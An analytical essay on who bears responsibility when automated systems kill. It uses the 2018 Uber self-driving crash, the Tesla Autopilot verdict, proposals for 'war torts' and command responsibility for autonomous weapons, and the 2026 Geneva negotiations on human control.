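No one who approved a target from Lavender or Maven is publicly known to have been tried, but an Arizona court has convicted Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise an automated car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Vasquez was alone in the car, which was driving itself. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

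The evidence about this crash is far better than for any strike in Gaza or Iran. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, obtained the car's sensor data and a video of Vasquez. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what happened almost second by second.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

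| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car planned to steer around her |
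| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The software held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |

Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of its earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something that had just appeared. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

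The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the car stopped in time or slowed considerably.

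Uber's replacement was weaker. It waited one second before emergency braking, in case of a false alarm, and then used at most about three-quarters of the car's maximum braking on that road. If that was not enough to prevent a crash, it would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. Uber relied on the driver to act during the one-second delay, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

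### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 minutes, 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. Records show her account was streaming the television show *The Voice* throughout the trip.

Her lawyers denied that she was watching the show. In *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that it was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was only listening, which Uber allowed. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to monitor a constant stream of messages. If that is true, her employer's instructions caused much of the distraction. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that her work phone was on the passenger seat, that her personal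 phone was in her purse, and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not. No trial tested these accounts, but in all of them she was looking away from the road.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Kratter and Morrison had argued in an earlier court filing, *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, that Vasquez had only 1.8 seconds. They subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car would need to stop from the 3.9 seconds between it leaving a bend and the impact.

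That subtraction is wrong because a car braking to a halt covers only about half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. At 44 mph, with the braking that police measured, the car would have stopped in about 70 feet. It was 243 feet away when it left the bend, so a driver had about 2.7 seconds to start braking. The NTSB's figure of 1.9 seconds seems to contain the same mistake.

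### One defendant

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so its prosecutors asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide whether to bring charges. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

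In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide (KJZZ, *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death*, 2020). The state would have had to prove that her conduct was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. Her lawyers objected that prosecutors had compared her with the driver of an ordinary car rather than with someone else monitoring an automated one.

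That objection matters for anyone who supervises a weapon. A standard for monitors might be more lenient than one for drivers, because people find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely fails, or stricter, because watching is most of the job. The court never ruled on this because Vasquez accepted a plea bargain.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is a more culpable state of mind than negligence, but endangerment does not require a death.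 Vasquez therefore admitted to consciously risking someone's life, not to killing Herzberg. Her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking, since defendants also accept plea bargains to avoid the risk of a trial.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Vasquez's lawyers say Uber settled within ten days, and they suspect it wanted to keep its internal documents out of court.

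### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputations of the machine and its builders. This can happen by accident or by design, according to EPIC's summary of Elish's work. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the term to airline pilots, and John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* applies it to Vasquez.

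Elish's idea points to a risk in requiring every weapon to depend on a person. An army could meet the requirement by seating a soldier in front of a screen. If the weapon then struck a bus, prosecutors would have someone to charge, which would seem to close the legal accountability gap. But if the soldier could not have known about the bus or stopped the strike, a conviction would punish an innocent person and leave the responsibility gap open.

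A conviction closes the accountability gap only if the convicted person had the knowledge and control that blame requires, and only for that person's share of the failure. Otherwise it hides the gap by misplacing blame. Suppose Vasquez had been watching the road and Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked van one second before the impact. Nobody could have stopped the car in time, so convicting Vasquez would not have closed the gap.

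Blaming the wrong person can also leave the danger in place, because a company or an army that can blame everything on an operator may see less need to make its system safer. Uber did make its cars safer, but it did so well before the indictment, so the prosecution did not prompt the changes. By the end of 2018 it had reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car avoided Herzberg.

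### The case for convicting Vasquez

The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had given her at least three weeks of training, forbidden phone use and told her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel. She could brake whenever she wanted. She also knew about the hazard, because she and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. (Her lawyers' claim that she had driven this route 73 times without meeting one is hard to square with that.)

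Vasquez's involvement was therefore not nominal by the test of information, time and authority. She could have looked through the windscreen, whereas the Patriot crews had only a misleading symbol on a screen.

Her best defence is that Uber had given her a job people do badly. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop monitoring a machine closely because it rarely fails, and cites research showing that people are very poor at this. A supervisor may therefore nominally have enough time and authority to intervene but be unable to stay alert for a whole shift.

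This is a good reason not to expect perfect attention, but it explains a wandering mind better than it explains repeatedly looking at a phone. Most people cannot concentrate for hours on an empty road, but they can put a phone away. Having done nothing to affect the car's course until the last moment does not excuse her either. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a lifeguard who never leaves his chair contributes nothing to whether swimmers survive, yet he is to blame if one drowns while he is reading.

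Her conviction therefore seems fair if she was watching the show, and it fits her conduct better than a homicide conviction would have. It is harder to defend if she was reading messages Uber required her to read. Either way, it did not address the decisions Uber's managers made.

| | Vasquez | Uber's managers |
|---|---|---|
| What did they know? | That people often crossed away from crosswalks. Her lawyers say she did not know that Volvo's braking was off | That Volvo's braking was off, and that 18 operators had broken the phone rule in under a year |
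| What could they change? | She could watch the road and brake | They could keep two people in each car, check the videos of drivers or improve the braking |
| What consequences followed? | A conviction for endangerment and three years' probation | No criminal charges. The company paid the family and ended its tests in Arizona |
| Was that deserved? | Probably, for not watching the road | The payment was. Whether any manager deserved a charge is unclear, because the prosecutor gave no reasons |

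The 18 operators are strong evidence against Uber. It rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Even so, about five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two people to one, partly to run more cars. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that everything about the crash was predictable "except for the exact time and place". The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, though it does not assign legal fault.

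### The Benavides verdict

In 2025 a Florida jury divided the fault for another crash between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

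McGee had already settled with the victims' side, according to CBT News. Tesla argued that he was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the losses at about $129 million. It ordered Tesla to pay its share, with $19.5 million going to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

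In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million if calculated from only Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

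Even if the verdict is overturned, it shows how a court can blame a distracted driver without excusing the manufacturer. The criminal case in Tempe could decide only whether Vasquez was guilty, and because Uber settled, no civil jury divided the fault between Vasquez and Uber. Punitive damages also let a jury punish a company without proof that any one employee committed a crime. The percentages are imprecise, however, and another jury might have put Tesla's share of the fault at 10% or 60%.

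### What carries over to weapons

The design mistake at Tempe could easily recur in a weapon. Engineers may leave out an automatic safeguard because a person is there to intervene, even though that person is the part of the system most likely to miss a rare failure. A soldier on the loop may, like Vasquez, have to watch for hours and then act within a few seconds.

But Vasquez could have put her phone away, complained about working alone or resigned. A soldier whose officers order him to watch twelve weapons at once usually has to obey, because the order is unwise but not plainly unlawful. If he misses an error by one of them, more of the blame belongs to whoever gave the order.

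Gross carelessness that kills a pedestrian can be homicide, but there is no general war crime of negligent killing, and it is disputed whether even recklessness is enough for a war crime. A supervisor who watched television while a weapon attacked a bus would therefore be more likely to face military discipline for neglecting his duty than a war crimes trial.

A verdict like the one in Benavides would be much harder to win against an arms manufacturer. American arms contractors have immunities that Tesla lacked, and these could end a case before a jury assigned shares of fault. The victims of a foreign air strike may not even get to court, since they would have to find out which weapon hit them and then sue in the country that fired it.

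There is also no equivalent of the NTSB for air strikes. The NTSB published its findings 20 months after Herzberg's death, including those that embarrassed Uber and the state of Arizona. The armed forces that carry out a strike usually hold the sensor data and crew recordings. Unless they release them, outsiders can't tell whether a supervisor ignored a clear view of the bus or never had one.

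## War torts: a proposal to make states pay without proof of fault

Elaine Herzberg's family received money from Uber even though prosecutors found no crime by the company. A tort is a civil wrong of this kind, for which an injured person can claim compensation without proving a crime. In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes an equivalent for war. She thinks lawyers should ask what kind of liability suits autonomous weapons, rather than who is guilty when one commits a war crime, and she answers that the state that fields them should pay.

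The proposal challenges the claim that accountability needs a human controller, because a state can compensate a victim's family whether or not one of its soldiers controlled the weapon.

### Which acts would count, and who would pay

In the 2016 version, a war tort is a serious violation of IHL for which a state is responsible. The same act can also be a war crime, just as a punch can lead to both a prosecution and a lawsuit. Crootof wants strict liability for autonomous weapons, so the state would pay for the harm even if everyone involved took proper care.

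One of her reasons is that, with a weapon this complex, a family could hardly ever prove which programmer, manufacturer or officer was careless, or that the carelessness caused the deaths. Her other main reason is that if states paid only for negligence, a careful army would owe nothing however often it launched the weapons. Under strict liability, it would pay for each wrongful death, so it would have a reason to launch less often as well as more carefully. Domestic law also holds keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable.

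The state pays because it has the money, chooses the weapons and can change them. Crootof describes the state as standing in for the designers, manufacturers, programmers and users. This fits Bo's view that accountability should cover the linked errors of a whole system of people and machines, since nobody has to separate those errors before the family is paid.

In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extended the idea to every weapon and to lawful harm, including proportionate civilian deaths and reasonable mistakes. At present, if an unlawful attack destroys one family's house and a lawful attack destroys their neighbours' house, only the first family is owed compensation.

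The wider version repairs two weaknesses in the first version. If a commander reasonably relied on a well-tested weapon, a classification error may not violate IHL, and a state that had accepted strict liability for violations could still refuse to pay. The first version could also push armies towards weapons that hit civilians by mistake more often. Suppose an autonomous weapon does so in 5 attacks out of 1,000 and piloted aircraft do so in 8. If only the autonomous weapon carries strict liability, an army can save money by using piloted aircraft.

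### What families can get now

States already owe reparation for their breaches of international law, but Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls this compensation "depersonalized". The law treats an injury to a person as an injury to that person's state, so the state makes the claim and receives the money. According to Crootof (2022), in *The Case for War Torts*, states regularly give up these claims in peace treaties, and states that are paid need not pass any of the money on to the victims.

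In February 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm to people, property and the environment. The legal scholar Haim Abraham notes in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023) that the victims themselves had no right to bring the case. The court did not explain how it reached its figures, and one judge complained that they had been "snatched from thin air".

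Criminal courts seldom compensate victims. By late 2022 the ICC had ordered reparations in three cases, and only one, against Ahmad al Mahdi, required individual payments meant to cover people's losses. He could not afford them, so the payments fell to a trust fund that depends largely on donations.

Armies also make condolence payments, which they call *ex gratia*, or given as a favour. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Families had no right to this money, and it came with no admission of fault. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the United States offered to compensate the families within days, but it contested jurisdiction when Iran sued. Crootof infers that states object more to being accused than to paying. A war tort would make payment a legal obligation.

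### Where they would bring a claim

The International Court of Justice is a poor forum because it can hear a case only if the states involved consent. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof suggested a special tribunal limited to autonomous weapons, which states might find less threatening. Since few bereaved families can afford to sue a foreign government, independent officials called "International Representative Plaintiffs" could sue on their behalf.

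In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) is less committed to a single mechanism than in her earlier work. She compares tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, domestic courts and mixtures of these. A commission could pay quickly on modest evidence, as an insurer does. A tribunal would take longer but could establish what happened. She has suggested offering both and letting claimants choose, which she compares to the fund for victims of the September 11 attacks.

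### A strike that kills ten civilians

Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers along ten kilometres of road at night. In tests, one attack in 200 hit a civilian vehicle, a lower rate than the army's pilots achieve. The captain who launches the weapon knows this figure and has checked that the road is normally empty at that hour. A minibus drives by, taking builders home with steel pipes on its roof. The software classifies it as a rocket launcher, and the weapon attacks it, killing ten people.

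The captain did not intend to kill civilians and took a small risk that seems justified, so no court is likely to convict him. Under a war torts scheme, the case would go roughly as follows:

1. The families show that the dead were civilians and that this state's weapon killed them. They do not have to explain the software. If several armies were using similar weapons nearby, even this could be difficult unless the scheme obliged states to hand over their launch records.
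2. The state replies that the mistake was reasonable. In the 2016 version this might defeat the claim, because there may have been no violation. In the 2022 version it makes no difference.
3. The state may try to prove that the victims knowingly took an unreasonable risk, a defence Crootof allows. If the driver went around a military roadblock, his family might lose its claim. The passengers asleep in the back would probably keep theirs.
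4. The tribunal or commission sets the award. At an invented rate of $200,000 per death, the ten families receive $2 million.

The families get the money and an official finding that their relatives were civilians, but no one is convicted. If the families chose the quick procedure, they may never learn about the pipes.

The captain's position is almost the same as it is today. He pays nothing, though he may have to give evidence. If he had sent the weapon over a crowded market, the army could still discipline him, and a prosecutor could still charge him if he had the necessary state of mind.

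Today the state could call the deaths a tragic accident, offer a condolence payment or nothing, and consider the matter closed. Under war torts it would owe $2 million, and more if the software kept misidentifying pipes as rockets.

### Holding more commanders responsible

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Matthew Miller, a US Army lawyer, would rather build on the duties officers already have. He defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must understand what the weapon can and cannot do, be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and be able to investigate if it does something unexpected.

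His own example is an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, choose hours with little traffic and put up roadblocks. Nearer to houses, she might need to mark areas where it may not fire, or have a person supervise it. If the enemy could jam the supervisor's link, she would also have to decide beforehand whether the weapon should keep operating or stop when the link failed.

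In Miller's view, a commander who neglects such measures or should have known about a defect may be criminally liable. If headquarters misinformed her about the weapon's reliability, the higher commander may face discipline instead. But neither would be guilty if a first accident was truly unforeseeable. Miller denies that this is a loophole, making the same point as Heller about ordinary weapons that malfunction. The commander must have the accident investigated, and she loses her excuse if she ignores it and keeps using the weapon.

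In the minibus case, then, the captain is innocent and the families get an investigation. The army must also be able to find out why the software failed. If it can't, it must severely restrict the weapon or stop using it.

Miller is too confident that only the first accident of a given kind is unforeseeable. The next victims may be in a fire engine with a ladder on its roof, or a lorry carrying drainpipes in the snow. A defence lawyer would call these new mistakes, even if a prosecutor called them the same one. A weapon with thirty separate flaws could also cause thirty accidents that were each the first of their kind.

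Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, go much further. They write mainly about decision-support systems such as Lavender, which they want courts to treat as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators would then count as commanders of the software, alongside officers in the field, and each could be guilty of a war crime they should have prevented. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability. They also propose convicting people as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely.

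One of their examples hardly needs the new doctrine. In Gaza, an AI system estimated the location of a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, from intercepted calls. Israeli officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Because people foresaw that harm, a prosecutor could ask, without treating any software as a subordinate, whether it was clearly excessive.

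The doctrine would matter more for the minibus if an engineer had overlooked test images showing that the software confused pipes with rockets. She would not have known of the danger but should have, and Scharf and Bazzy would consider that enough for criminal liability. Crootof objects that if negligence were a crime in war, every commander would be a criminal and convictions would lose their meaning. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, Crootof (2024) calls criminalizing negligence "misguided and insufficient", since many unintended deaths involve no negligence.

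Her first objection is weaker than she suggests. Armies could punish gross carelessness as a separate offence, with a lighter sentence, without calling the engineer a war criminal. But she is right that this would not help the ten families if the engineer had been careful.

### Orders agreed in advance

In an advance care directive, patients record what doctors should do if the patients can no longer decide for themselves. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons. People with the authority to decide would settle beforehand, with expert advice and no time pressure, what an autonomous system may do and who is accountable for it.

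The idea suits weapons that work too fast or too slowly for people to follow. Commanders could slow down a simulation of a fast system, or speed up one of a slow undersea vehicle, and judge its decisions at a human pace. They could test a swarm against many risks before writing its orders. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

For the strike on the road, the directive might make the captain answerable for where and when it took place, a colonel for accepting one wrong attack in 200, and the head of testing for the accuracy of that error rate. Each person would then answer for something they had decided, unlike under the "blank check" of Champagne and Tonkens. This would be especially useful where a committee would otherwise share responsibility for a policy.

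A signature doesn't give anyone control, however. An army could write a lieutenant's name beside a risk that only a general could have reduced, creating a moral crumple zone on paper before the weapon was launched. The medical comparison is also limited, because patients sign for what will happen to their own bodies, while the people on the minibus signed nothing. Devitt offers only a method and leaves the legal requirements to others. She also accepts that a directive may not explain behaviour that nobody anticipated, such as mistaking pipes for rockets.

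### Does paying express blame?

Compensation does not give victims the condemnation of a guilty party that Human Rights Watch wants. Crootof replies that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, and that a finding against the state would publicly acknowledge what it did. Her reply seems sufficient in the minibus case. If everyone took care, there is no guilty party to condemn, and convicting the captain would comfort the families by falsely declaring him guilty.

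The objection is stronger if somebody was at fault. A government might pay quickly to avoid further investigation, as Rafaela Vasquez's lawyers suspected Uber of doing. A scheme could prevent this by requiring the state to investigate and publish its findings even after it has paid.

Abraham has almost the opposite worry, that making states pay for war torts would treat lawful attacks as wrongs. In peacetime people may not injure one another without consent or authority, but in war the law permits some injuries. He would keep the duty to pay for breaches of the law of war and continue to let only states bring claims. Under his approach, the ten families would get nothing if the mistake on the road was reasonable.

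One way around his objection is to call the payment something other than damages. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) proposes that states compensate any civilian whom their military operations harm. The model is an American programme from the Second World War era that covers military contractors injured by war hazards. Workers' compensation does not imply that an employer did wrong, so a state could pay without contradicting the law that allowed the attack. The payment would also express even less blame than damages for a war tort.

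### Would states agree, and would they take more care?

States have a discouraging record of consenting to liability. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have come into force. Crootof hopes that war will be different because many states already make voluntary payments and might accept a formal duty to pay if it did not label them criminals. She also predicts that after the first disaster with an autonomous weapon, the public will demand someone to blame, and states will prefer to pay rather than see criminal law stretched to convict someone.

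That prediction looks optimistic after Minab, since the United States is not known to have paid the families or tried anyone. The armies most likely to use these weapons would also expect the largest bills. A national scheme like the one for contractors seems more achievable because a parliament can create one without waiting for other countries, though the parliament can also repeal it.

Even states that agreed might treat the payments as a cost of business. In the invented case, one attack in 200 kills ten people at $200,000 each, so the expected cost is

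0.005 × 10 × $200,000 = $10,000 per attack

which is less than the price of most guided missiles. If it cost $10 million to retrain the software and halve its error rate, the army would save $5,000 per attack and would need 2,000 attacks to recover the expense. At $2 million per death, it would need 200.

The size of the award therefore matters as much as the liability rule. Courts often base damages on lost earnings, so states would pay least for mistakes in the poorest countries. A fixed sum for each death would avoid this. In *Avoid or compensate?* (2009), Yaël Ronen warns more generally that liability without fault would probably upset the existing balance of interests in the law of war.

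According to Abraham, Crootof herself doubts that paying would directly make states more careful. She expects more benefit from the information that claims would produce. If forty families in different provinces reported strikes on vehicles carrying pipes, somebody could notice the pattern. Paying would not make an unlawful attack legal, so an officer who knowingly ordered an attack on civilians would still be a war criminal.

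### What each proposal would deliver

| | Explanation | Punishment | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| War torts | Some, and more from a tribunal than from a quick claims procedure | None, but prosecutors can still bring charges | Yes, if the state joins and pays |
| Miller's command responsibility | Yes, because commanders must have accidents investigated | Only for commanders who knew or should have known of the danger | None |
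| Scharf and Bazzy's wider version | Through investigations and trials | Yes, including careless developers and buyers | None guaranteed |
| Advance control directives | A record of who decided what, though perhaps not of why the software failed | Only if existing law makes the person guilty | None |

War torts help the families most, and they don't require a human controller. A state can owe money for a weapon that nobody controlled, so the argument for human control fails if accountability means compensation. It still holds if accountability means punishment, because no payment makes it fair to imprison a captain for something he could neither foresee nor prevent. Crootof accepts this part of Sparrow's reasoning but rejects his conclusion that armies should not use such weapons.

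There are other reasons to want human control. Compensation arrives after people have died, and Crootof writes that anyone would rather prevent a harm than be paid for it. Crootof, who has advised the Pentagon's research agency DARPA on ethics, describes a DARPA programme on urban reconnaissance in which an ethics group asked for a clearer and less biasing display. The engineers welcomed this as good design, and the operator ended up with more information and options. People also cannot take the precautions that IHL requires if they cannot limit where and when a weapon operates.

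This argument does not imply that a person must approve every shot. In the attack on the road, a reviewer with a good camera picture might have seen passengers and stopped it, but one who saw only the word "launcher" would probably have approved it, and the state would owe the families the same $2 million.

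## The Geneva text of September 2026 on human judgement and accountability

The law of war requires attackers to limit the effects of their weapons, but it does not specify how much control over an autonomous weapon that takes. The expert group in Geneva spent three years looking for an answer that every state could accept. When its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result, he said the group had met formally for 30 days, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The group worked by consensus, so a single state could block a sentence that the other 127 members of the convention wanted.

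The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch notes that the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. In den Bosch had stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The delegates agreed on a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible future instrument.

Published accounts cover the report's main points but leave unclear what happened to some clauses. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the report's definition. In den Bosch summarised the contents a week later, and Human Rights Watch listed what the last revisions removed. The comparison of the adopted report with the December 2025 draft relies on these accounts and on transcripts of the final week's debates.

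| In the December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human judgement and control are needed to comply with international law | Weakened. The phrase became "control and human judgment", and the reference to law became narrower |
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics | The reference to ethics is gone. The chain of command was still there on 3 September, and Human Rights Watch does not list it as cut |
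| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Measures of control survived, but the final wording of these limits is unclear |
| People understand what the weapon can and cannot do | Weakened. Its use and expected effects must be such that people *can* understand them |
| Understandable interfaces | Unclear |
| Measures against automation bias | A safeguard on bias was still there on 3 September. The final wording is unclear |
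| Internal mechanisms to investigate incidents | Probably weakened |
| Accountability cannot pass to machines | Measures on accountability survived. Whether this sentence did is unclear |
| The rules apply to design and development as well as use | Cut |
| States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Cut |

### "Control and human judgment"

Delegates argued for days about where to put the word "human". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. Israel wanted the opposite. According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, it argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel said that people can also exercise judgement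 when they design a system, plan a mission or activate a weapon. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the control an army needs.

Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. The version under discussion allowed them to exercise it "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh worried that this wording could make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

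Indirect control can work well, as it does when the commander studies an empty stretch of sea before firing a torpedo. But Bangladesh's worry is justified if the person in control has too little information, because even an officer who signs a mission order without reading it has formally exercised indirect control.

The wording on law changed too. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL", but Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted report refers only to IHL. The phrase in den Bosch used, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is broader and would include human rights law. The difference matters to victims because human rights courts can hear claims from families and require a state to investigate a death, while breaches of IHL mostly give rise to claims between states. But a non-binding report cannot repeal human rights law, so families keep the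 rights they already had.

### What the last revisions removed

The most widely reported cut concerned reliability. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, repeats another outlet's report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation in the last 15 hours. Human Rights Watch also says the two countries were among those that weakened the text, and lists explainability and traceability among the losses.

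The December draft contains none of these four terms, so the adopted report is no weaker than that draft on this point. The terms would still have helped a prosecutor prove whose mistake caused an attack.

Removing design and development from the text matters more for accountability. The people who wrote the Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles, and the engineers who limited the Uber car's automatic braking, made their mistakes long before anyone died. Rules that cover only the use of a weapon lead investigators to focus on the last people who handled it.

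The text still addresses design indirectly, through legal reviews. Türkiye's statement on the final evening shows that the text still contained these reviews, which in the December draft covered a weapon's development, purchase and later modifications. A review could therefore catch a dangerous design, but it would not by itself hold the designer accountable.

In den Bosch removed the clause on manufacturing and transfer. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for 3 September, he explained that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations they already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text over it.

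### What remains on accountability

In den Bosch said that the same revision reduced one of the last paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He probably meant the clause on investigations. Even the December version would have done little for the families in Minab, because it would have required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, reporting and appropriate action, but not publication. The Pentagon could claim to have met much of that requirement while keeping its findings on the school strike secret.

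The statement that accountability cannot be transferred to machines is much less contentious. The convention's members endorsed the same idea in 2019 as one of eleven guiding principles, so it would still stand if the group had dropped it from the new text. But it doesn't establish which person is accountable for an attack. In the December draft, people remain accountable "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", so an officer who decided only to launch a weapon would answer for the launch. If the weapon then attacked a minibus full of builders and nobody had decided on that attack, this wording would not identify anyone as accountable for it.

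The next paragraph of the December GGE on LAWS draft went further, requiring states to ensure individual accountability in accordance with their obligations under IHL. This requirement might lead an army to record who approved each mission, but it creates no new crime and does not change what a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind.

### A reviewer with 20 seconds

The Geneva text may not apply to an officer who approves each target from a list after about 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender. The text covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Lavender, as officers described it, only marked people for others to approve and attack.

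The position changes if the software and the weapons form a network that could attack by itself. Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or main function. According to the United Nations transcript, the group had rejected definitions based on purpose. A drone with a "confirm" button that its crew can switch off would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon even when the crew leaves it on.

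Sari sees a related difficulty in the adopted version, which requires only that the weapon and its other components operate together. The December draft required them to be "functionally integrated". In a modern network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it, and the closest aircraft may fire. The combination can differ from one strike to the next, so an army cannot always say in advance what the autonomous weapon consists of. Targeting software might become part of an autonomous weapon as soon as a drone can act on the software's output without human help.

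If the reviewer's system is covered, he can satisfy most of the December measures on paper:

- **Chain of command.** He belongs to one, and he is a human who assesses whether the strike is lawful. The draft sets no minimum time for that assessment and does not list the evidence he must see.
- **Interfaces.** A screen that shows a name and a score is easy to understand. It just doesn't tell him whether the man is a militant.
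- **Automation bias.** States should reduce it "as much as possible". An army could give its reviewers a lecture on the subject and still expect dozens of approvals a day.

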